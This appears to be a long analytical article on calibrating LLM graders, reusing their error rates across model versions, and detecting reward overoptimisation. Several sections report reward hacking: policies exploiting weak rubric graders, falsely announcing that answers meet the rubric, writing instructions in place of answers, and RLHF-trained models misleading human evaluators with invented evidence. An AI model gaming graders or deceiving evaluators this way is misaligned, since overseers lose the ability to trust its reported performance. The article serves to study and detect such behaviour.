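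This leniency explains why the raw comparisons were fairly accurate. Differential error favoured the newer version by about seven points on average. This more than offset the shrinkage, leaving an average error of about three points in the newer version's favour. In eight comparisons, the graders' verdicts showed a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm. For one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6. But the graders never confidently preferred a version that was clearly worse, and their conclusions differed from those of the tests in only 18% of comparisons. For a simulated grader without differential error, the figure was about a third, mostly because shrinkage hid real improvements.

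The tests are an imperfect reference. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of patches alongside the official fix. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most graders had accepted, and for 49% of the successful patches that most graders had rejected. If its verdicts are correct, the graders' true J is higher than the measured one and transported calibration would do less damage. The share of disputed failures was unrelated to the agent's strength, so faulty tests probably do not explain the graders' leniency towards stronger agents. No person has yet reviewed the patches.

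Transported calibration did less damage on AgentRewardBench, where experts had labelled the work of four web agents. It raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7. Only 5 of the 14 model graders showed clear differential error, although the test was less likely to detect it with four agents.

### Why a grader adds little to a comparison of two versions

Collecting new labels for both versions' outputs on a random sample of tasks avoids the problem, because PPI++ can then estimate the gap between the versions without previously measured error rates. But the grader's verdicts add little precision. With 80 labelled tasks in the coding study, the labels alone gave a 95% interval 14.9 points wide, and PPI++ gave one 14.2 points wide, which is 5% narrower. Plain prediction-powered inference widened the interval to 19.8 points.

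Two versions of a system mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, but the grader may still give their outputs different verdicts on those tasks. Most tasks therefore only add noise to the grader's estimate of the difference in their performance.

The gain is again the number of unaided labels that one label is worth with the grader's help. If the grader has the same error rates on both versions, and their outcomes and the grader's errors are equally variable, then

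gain for the comparison − 1 = (gain for one score − 1) × (1 − r) / (1 − s),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes across tasks and s is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. For the 40% model in the earlier sections, the gain for one score was at most 1.53. With r at 0.6 and s at 0.2, the gain for a comparison is at most 1.27, and the possible saving in labels falls from 35% to 21%. The graders in the coding study started from a much lower gain. Theirs was about 1.13 for one score and 1.08 for a comparison.

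The few informative tasks may also be harder to grade. On AgentRewardBench, J was 0.55 on tasks where the two agents' outcomes differed and 0.67 on the others.

Comparing close versions therefore takes many labels, with or without a grader. Suppose two versions differ by five points overall and have different outcomes on a quarter of a benchmark's 300 tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* calculates that to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, evaluators need labels for both versions on about 217 tasks, or 202 with a grader as informative as the typical one on AgentRewardBench.

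### A reversed result on biology questions

A shared correction can reverse the order of two models and still produce a narrow interval. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Graded by the answer key, Gemma scored 76.6%, 4.8 points higher than Qwen's 71.8%.

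The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the right choice. Fiedler measured the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied those rates to both models, as a developer might if they had already labelled an older model's answers. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the grader.

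| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | — |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.99 on Qwen's answers but only 0.75 on Gemma's. Specificity was low on both, at 0.40 and 0.35. Putting these rates into the formula gives a δ of about −17 points. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives a predicted error of about −46 points, and the actual error was −38. The rates come from only 239 questions, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, by 22 points after the shared correction.

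Measuring the error rates separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use because J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ gave the right order with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but its interval still did not contain the true gap.

The way Fiedler set up the test may explain some of the graders' apparent errors. The graders assessed the reasoning, while the labels came from the final answer. If a grader rejected a correct answer because its reasoning was thin or faulty, that counted as a wrongful rejection, and Gemma may have produced more of these answers. As with the shop's policy in τ-bench, the grader and the labels measured slightly different things, and this affected one model more than the other.

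The problem was harder to foresee on the mathematics questions. Qwen and Gemma performed almost equally well, and the difference in the grader's J between them was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Safety tests and attacks

Outputs change more when researchers test whether attacks can make a model give harmful answers. An attack may add odd characters to a request or rewrite it many times, and the answers may look unlike anything in the grader's trusted set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four specialised safety graders on more than 6,000 human-labelled answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly better than chance. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and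 model. For example, one grader did worse than chance on one model's answers to plain harmful requests but better than chance on another's.

These figures exaggerate how badly the graders would do in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that a fifth automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The labellers also judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked, and a grader might reasonably apply a different standard.

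The study also shows that the choice of outputs can distort results even when a grader's error rates stay the same. Some attacks repeat a request up to 10,000 times and count as successful if the grader flags a single answer. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers will produce about ten false alarms, and the attack will appear to have worked. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed most effective turned out to be the least effective after adjusting for false alarms. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

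### Checking whether the old error rates still hold

A developer who wants to reuse old error rates can check them as follows:

1. Have experts label a random sample of the new model's outputs. To compare two versions, label both on the same tasks.
2. Correct each verdict with the old error rates, subtract the expert label, and test whether the average difference is zero.
3. Compare J on the old and new models' outputs, with a confidence interval for the difference.
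4. Compare sensitivity and specificity separately, then read the grader's mistakes and look for features that have become more common, such as long answers or a particular habit.
5. If a feature explains the change, correct outputs with and without it separately and weight the results by the new model's mix. Otherwise, use only the new model's labels or decline to publish a score.

The second step adapts a test from Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). They fit a curve that converts a grader's scores into expected labels for one model's outputs, then check whether the curve's average error is zero for each of the other models. They recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. For pass-or-fail verdicts corrected with old error rates, the average difference estimates δ/J directly.

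Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They fitted the curve to answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Its average error was close to zero for a second run of the same model, for the same model with a different prompt, and for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. But it overrated a system they had told to give confusing, unhelpful answers, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That system still ranked last, so they kept the ranking but declined to report its score. The labels came from GPT-5, and the grader was GPT-4.1 nano, from the same company. If the two models share biases, the curve would fit new systems better than it would with human labels.

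Passing the test is weak evidence, because a small sample can easily miss a large bias. With the old rates of 0.9 and 0.7 and a new model that passes 40% of its tasks, 200 labels measure δ/J only to within about nine points. The same 200 labels would measure the new model's pass rate directly to within about seven points, or 5.5 with PPI++. So a developer who collects enough labels to check the old error rates no longer needs those rates for that model. The check is useful only if it succeeds on several models in a row and so justifies labelling fewer outputs from the next one.

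An average of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, for instance if the grader is too generous to long answers and too harsh on short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test within bands of the grader's score.

The third step comes from Fiedler, who treats a clear difference in J as a warning but doesn't take a small difference as a guarantee that the errors match. J can stay the same even when both error rates change. If sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.65, J stays at 0.6, but the grader accepts five percentage points more of both the correct and the incorrect outputs. δ is then five points and the corrected score is 8.3 points too high, so the fourth step is to check the two rates separately.

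In the fourth step, counting is more reliable than accepting the grader's explanations. Li noticed the rule about tools in GPT-6 Sol's stated reasons, then counted how often each agent broke it.

Using several graders does not replace these checks. On τ-bench, the graders were biased in different directions, and requiring three of four to accept a conversation removed any detectable differential error. But on the coding tasks, all three graders favoured the stronger agents, and a majority vote still showed differential error in 11 of the 20 pairs.

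### The case for reusing a calibration

Labelling outputs from every new model is expensive, and supporters of transported calibration argue that it is often unnecessary. Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. That condition is most plausible for narrow checks, such as whether an answer states the same number as a reference solution. Landesberg and Narayan tested part of the claim by changing the share of positive labels in the trusted set from 30% to 70%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while their own curve was off by up to 14 points. But the test varied only the mix of labels, so it does not show that error rates stay the same when a new model writes the outputs.

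Zhou and colleagues' ANCHOR (2026) needs a weaker condition. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* describes it as applying a grader's calibration to new models, conditional on observed features. Any such method, like Lee and colleagues' separate corrections for short and long answers, assumes that the grader has the same error rates on outputs with the same features, whichever model wrote them. If that holds, a new model's outputs don't need to be labelled, even if it writes far more long answers than the old one.

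Better graders may also make it safer to reuse a calibration. On the part of the coding data that Claude Opus 5.5 graded before the outage, transported calibration raised the average error only from 3.5 points to 5.2.

The coding results still pose a problem for this view, because the graders treated agents differently even when they had the same outcome on the same task. Differences in which tasks the agents solved accounted for an average of 3.5 points of error, and differences specific to the agents accounted for 6.4. A feature-based correction would therefore need to use features of the patch as well as the task. In τ-bench, the relevant feature was easy to count, but someone had to identify it first.

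A feature's effect can also reverse between benchmarks. On AgentRewardBench's web tasks, graders were more likely to accept a failed attempt if other agents had solved the task. On the coding issues, they accepted failed attempts less often when other agents had succeeded, with a rate 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none of them had. A correction fitted to this relationship on the web tasks would push the coding scores in the wrong direction.

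Without trusted labels, a feature-based correction may be unable to separate bias from quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for graders that choose the better of two answers. If a grader usually picks the more elaborate answer, it may be biased towards elaboration, or the elaborate answers may really be better. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish them. Common corrections assume that quality and elaboration are unrelated. In tests designed to make that assumption true, the correction helped five cheap graders find many more of the best answers but did not help the strongest graders. On some other datasets, it made the results worse.

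A few expert labels can show whether it is safe to assume that the errors match. Xu and colleagues apply a correction only if it brings the grader closer to the experts on a small trusted set. In 6,000 trials with ten or more trusted labels, they never wrongly approved a correction this way, although they say the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Having the grader compare the same content in a plain and an elaborate style also reveals its style bias, without any expert labels.

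A fair test of transported calibration would fit the correction on older models, predict each new model's pass rate before anyone labels its outputs, and compare the predictions with the labels over many releases. The predictions would have to be at least as accurate as a small batch of fresh labels. With a hundred labels, the standard error on a 40% pass rate is 4.9 points. For the predictions to match that, δ has to stay below about three points for a grader with a J of 0.6, and below about 1.5 points for one with a J of 0.3. In the coding study, where J was mostly near or below 0.3, differential error averaged about seven points.

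## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

A released model may happen to write in a way that a grader favours, as some of the coding agents in the last section did. Training against the grader makes this systematic, because it reinforces every wrong answer that the grader accepts. A trusted set labelled before training cannot show which of the grader's mistakes will become common during it.

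### A rare error that becomes common

Suppose a policy produces three kinds of output, and the grader treats each kind the same way throughout training.

| Kind of output | Share before training | Share after training | How often the grader accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Ordinary error | 69.9% | 25% | 2% |
| Rare kind of error | 0.1% | 30% | 100% |

Before training, experts label 300 random outputs. The probability that none of them contains the rare kind of error is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. In that case, the developer would find that the grader accepts about 2% of incorrect outputs, which is close to the true rate at that point. The experts would have to label about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one error of the rare kind.

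Training covers far more outputs than that. A run with 20,000 tasks and 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers in a single pass. Even if the rare error stayed at one answer in a thousand, it would appear about 320 times and earn the full reward each time.

After training, the grader accepts (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.30) / 0.55 of the incorrect outputs, or about 55%. It now accepts 73% of all outputs, up from 30%, while the true pass rate has risen only from 30% to 45%. Correcting the 73% with the error rates from before training gives an estimated pass rate of 77%, which is even further from the true rate.

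Youden's J falls from 0.93 to 0.40 but stays above zero, so correct answers still receive higher rewards than incorrect ones on average. Reward hacking is still possible here because the rare kind of error receives a slightly higher reward than a correct answer. This error may also be easier to produce, since the same trick might work on tasks the policy can't solve.

### Overoptimising a reward model

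Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in older systems. Their graders were reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs and score each output. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The large model's score for the policy first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

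They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Let d be its square root. When they generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The first formula, chosen from results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

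More labels delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times in training didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

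√min(log M, K).

Once K reaches about log M, further training adds nothing unless the developer also collects more labels. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit by only about 15%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people. But the theory assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen without any information about which answers are good, so labels collected during training, on outputs that the policy has started to favour, could be worth more.

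### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether a model can exploit a rubric, which might seem harder than exploiting a single score because each criterion is specific. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers but was not used in training.

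Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The researchers identified the criteria that the training grader marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected. A rate of zero means that each new credit was confirmed by at least one panel model.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
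|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

If the panel was right, most of the new credits given by the weak grader were wrong by the end of training. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise on the medical questions.

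The exploitation rate can rise without an increase in wrong credits, because a policy that stops improving earns fewer genuine new credits and the grader's mistakes then make up a larger share of the total. But results on HealthBench suggest that the policy did get worse. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which were not used in the training. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

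A developer could not easily have predicted such a large difference from an ordinary trusted set. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 was 0.76 on medical answers and 0.75 on science answers, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 on both. A developer who saw only these figures could reasonably have chosen the cheaper grader.

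The types of mistake did not change during training, unlike in the invented example, where a rare type became the most common. A language model classified 53,447 cases in which a grader had wrongly given credit. In 36% of them, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it had credited something missing from the answer, and in 29% it had accepted a related but different point. These proportions were similar for both graders and at every stage of training, although the weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes. A trusted set could therefore have revealed the types of mistake in advance, though not how common they would become.

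### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader would reward the wrong behaviour if the rubric omitted something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it. For the medical policy trained with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

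On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore gain points by adding material, even if some of it was wrong.

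The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline, because the panel had to count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that the rubric had encouraged. The result is still a problem for anyone who validates a grader one criterion at a time. Experts who label only whether each criterion is met will find nothing wrong with an answer that meets the criteria but misleads the patient elsewhere, so some of the labels have to cover the whole answer.

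### Changing the criteria at every step

If the same criteria earn points at every training step, a policy can learn a template that satisfies the easy ones on any question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable.

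GPT-4o-mini graded the policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, checked it every 20 steps. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

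Dropping half of the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training by two points on the medical questions and seven on the science ones, but the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every result comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues ran one medical setting twice, using a smaller policy and dropping half of the criteria. The first run averaged 26.2% late in training and the second 23.1%, while the run that dropped none averaged 23.2%. The science result is more convincing, since dropping either 30% or 50% of the criteria improved the largest policy by more than six points.

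### Answers that claim to be correct

A policy can also earn credit by announcing that its answer meets the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a policy that first imitated answers from a larger model and then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In one case, the policy was asked to derive a formula in statistical physics. It gave no derivation, but wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks, while another policy's answer that did contain formulas received 0.65.

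By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness in 75.2% of the policy's answers. The researchers regraded the flagged answers with the same model, this time telling it to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

Another policy, trained first by a different method, made such claims in only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely changed. But the researchers regraded only the flagged answers, so both scores still include any other mistakes by the grader.

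In a further run, the policy imitated answers that the larger model had written without being told to maximise its score. The policy learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When asked to explain why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and received full marks. A developer who had fixed the grader after the first run could easily have missed this.

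### The reference was another model

None of these studies had experts label the trained policies' answers. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used larger reward models as the reference, and the two Scale AI studies used stronger language models. Wang et al. used the original grader with stricter instructions.

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference model could not explain their result, because it would not make that model's score fall while the training grader's rose. They acknowledge that a bias that changes as the policy changes could. For instance, if a reference model scores long, heavily formatted answers lower than experts do, it will underrate a policy that increasingly writes them. The reference model could also overrate the policy, because it may miss some of the same mistakes as the training grader.

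Experts could check the main finding with few labels. If they judged 100 of the new credits from the start of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run and 100 from the end, each exploitation rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to tell 39% from 65%. At five minutes per label, the labelling would take about 17 hours.

### Labelling outputs from each checkpoint

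Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If experts label a random sample of outputs from each checkpoint, the trusted set stays current. Exploits also become much easier to find as they spread. In the invented example, finding the rare error takes about 3,000 labels at the start, but about 60 once it makes up 5% of outputs.

Most of these labels should go to outputs that the grader accepts, because training reinforces those. In the example, 5% of accepted outputs are wrong before training and 42% afterwards. Suppose experts label 50 accepted outputs at each checkpoint, and the developer stops training if at least eight are wrong. If the true share of wrong outputs stays at 5%, the risk of a false alarm over 19 checkpoints is about 6%. If it rises to 15%, each check has about a 50% chance of detecting the change, and at 25% the chance is 95%.

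This takes 950 labels, or about $40,000 at the five minutes per label and $500 an hour assumed earlier for medical work. Checking only five checkpoints would cost about $10,000, but an exploit would have longer to spread between checks. The developer should also have experts occasionally label some rejected outputs, in case the grader has started to reject good answers written in a new style.

### When to stop

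A small fall in the policy's true score takes many expert labels to detect, so it is hard to stop training as soon as the score starts to fall. In the medical run without dropout from *Rubric Dropout*, the score given by the stronger grader fell about three points from its peak. If experts gave each output a single pass or fail, they would need about 3,600 labels at each of two checkpoints for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The fall on the science questions was much larger, and they would need only about 80 labels at each checkpoint for the same chance of detecting it.

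The grader's errors are easier to detect. In the same medical run, the gap between the two graders' scores grew from 29 points to 44, almost entirely because the training grader credited criteria that the stronger one rejected. A developer could detect a change of that size with about 160 labels at each checkpoint, or somewhat more if several labels come from the same answer. The developer can therefore stop training when wrong acceptances clearly rise, without waiting for proof that quality has fallen, and go back to the last checkpoint that passed.

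Two other rules need no new labels during training. One sets a limit on the KL divergence in advance. Aouad and colleagues suggest that this limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But a limit that suits one training method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that both improving and overoptimising the policy took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with picking the best of several answers.

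The other rule uses the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. When the policy was trained against the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training. The method takes little compute, but it can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric it was given.

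### Repairing the grader and continuing

Stopping means giving up the rest of the planned training, so a developer may prefer to fix the grader and carry on. The checkpoint labels show what to fix. Sometimes a new instruction is enough, as with the one to ignore claims of correctness, and a few dozen examples may be enough to write it. Training a new reward model takes far more labels. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, which gives a rough idea of the scale, although their models were much older.

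The developer can't use the same labels to repair the grader and to test the repair, so they need a second sample with enough examples of the exploit. If the repaired grader rejects all of 60 new examples, it probably accepts the exploit less than 5% of the time. If 5% of outputs contain the exploit, the developer would have to label about 1,200 random outputs to find 60 examples. A keyword search can find them faster if the exploit has a recognisable form. The developer still needs an ordinary random sample to check that the repair hasn't made the grader reject good answers. They also have to keep labelling outputs from checkpoints, because the policy may learn to exploit another weakness.

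Some flaws in a rubric can be fixed before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write poor answers that earned full marks under a rubric, and then to revise the rubric so that those answers no longer did. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one attempt. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The process used no expert labels. The same model wrote the poor answers, judged whether they were poor and revised the rubric, so a defect it can't recognise will stay in the rubric, and a policy may still learn to exploit it.

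### People can be misled too

Checkpoint labelling assumes that the experts stay accurate as the policy changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience. The freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

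In one version of the reading task, the policy was trained against a reward model that imitated human evaluators. The freelancers accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Training against a more general reward model had nearly the same effect. The students' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. The models barely improved at the tasks.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that the students wrote. In training, the programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

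The models were small and are now outdated, and the time limits were severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. Groups of people with no time limit produced the reference answers to the same questions, so the task was within human ability. The result applies most directly to developers who pay for quick labels.

Such labels can hide an exploit. In the invented example, 42% of accepted outputs are wrong after training. If experts recognise only 35% of those errors, they will report that about 15% of the accepted outputs are wrong, and the rule of stopping at eight errors in 50 will fail to trigger about half the time. A developer can measure how many errors the experts miss by giving them gold questions made from the policy's recent outputs on tasks that have a reliable answer key. If the experts start accepting more of the known errors,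 they need more time, better tools or a reference answer.

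## How trusted sets lose discriminating power as models improve

A trusted set also becomes less useful as models get better, even if nobody trains them against the grader. The outputs in the set come from older models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current ones. A developer can avoid this by having experts label a current model's outputs. But a very good model makes few mistakes, and the experts may not find enough of them to test the grader.

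### Newer outputs are harder to grade

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how well graders handle answers from newer models. They divided nine small open models from 2024 and early 2025 into an older, weaker group and a mostly newer, stronger one. The weaker models answered 17% to 26% of olympiad-style mathematics questions correctly, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. The grader compared two answers to a question from the same model, one right and one wrong. It scored a point only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

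Three models with no special training as graders scored 31% to 41% when grading the older models' answers and 28% to 38% when grading the newer models' answers to the same questions. The newer models' wrong answers were apparently harder to tell from their right ones.

Singh and colleagues then trained each of the three as a grader by three methods, using either the older or the newer answers. The table shows the range of results on the mathematics questions.

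| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Trained on older answers: grading newer answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Grading newer answers: training on newer answers instead of older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Grading older answers: training on newer answers instead of older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| Grading answers to new questions instead of questions seen in training | −10.2 to +0.6 |

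A trusted set of older answers would therefore have overstated these graders' accuracy on newer answers by up to six points. Each accuracy figure comes from about 2,500 pairs and is uncertain by about two points, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but all nine graders did worse on the newer answers. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the drop was at most two points.

Training the old graders further on newer answers helped less than Singh and colleagues suggest when they call it the more balanced option. Their appendix shows that further training raised the three graders' accuracy on newer answers by 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

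### When failures become rare

If 97% of a model's outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 labelled outputs will contain about six failures. If the grader rejects five of six, its measured specificity is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to more than 99%. The developer can't tell whether the grader misses most failures or hardly any. The same sample measures sensitivity well, because it includes about 194 correct outputs.

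Measuring a specificity of 0.7 to within nine percentage points takes about 100 labelled failures. The table shows how many randomly chosen outputs experts would have to label to find that many, and how many labels the grader from the earlier sections (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) could save when estimating the pass rate.

| True pass rate | Failures in 200 random labels | Random labels needed to find 100 failures | Labels the grader saves, at most |
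|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 170 | 35% |
| 90% | 20 | 1,000 | 24% |
| 97% | 6 | 3,300 | 10% |
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 4% |

At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, 3,300 labels cost about $140,000.

A developer who only wants to estimate the pass rate needs far fewer labels. With 200 labels and a pass rate of 97%, the standard error is 1.2 points. That error is still too large for comparing two very good models. If one passes 97% of its tasks and the other 98.5%, the second fails half as often, but the developer needs about 1,500 labels per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

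In Singh and colleagues' data, usable failures are scarcer for stronger models. They had each model answer every question 20 times and kept only the questions that it got both right and wrong. Qwen 2 7B, one of the weaker models, gave both right and wrong answers to 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions, while Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest, did so for only 34%.

### How tests of graders were replaced

Public tests of graders have also lost discriminating power. In *RewardBench* (2024), a grader scores two answers to each prompt, and the test counts how often the better one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Within months, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported scores of up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as a whole as close to saturation, meaning scores are too near the maximum to separate good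 graders.

JudgeBench replaced easy pairs with 350 pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when it graded these pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, had the best score in the paper, 80.9%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the grader has to pick the one right answer out of four. Graders scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The top score in the paper is 84.1%, by a reward model from the company Skywork, which scored only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter.

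Some of that 20-point drop comes from the format. A grader that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time will pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The material was also new to the graders. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' graders than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which suggests some developers had tuned their graders to the original test.

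A harder test can separate graders that are about equally useful for training. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. Those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, provided they were built on the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts. The scores were much better at predicting how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

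### Labelling where graders disagree

A developer can find more failures by running two graders and sending the experts the outputs on which the graders disagree. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong. The table shows how the first grader does on them.

| | Both graders agree | Graders disagree | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 200 | 300 |
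| Failures the first grader rejects | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Correct outputs it accepts | 8,700 of 8,900 | 400 of 800 | 9,100 of 9,700 |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 50% | 94% |
| Specificity | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0 | 0.54 |

Among the disagreements, one output in five is a failure, compared with about one in 33 in a random sample. But on a set made only of disagreements, the selection would make the first grader look worthless, with a J of zero, when its true J is 0.54. Whenever two pass-or-fail graders disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their values of J on those outputs always add up to zero. Two equally good graders will therefore both appear no better than chance. The set would also leave out the 20 failures that both graders accept, which may be the most important ones to find.

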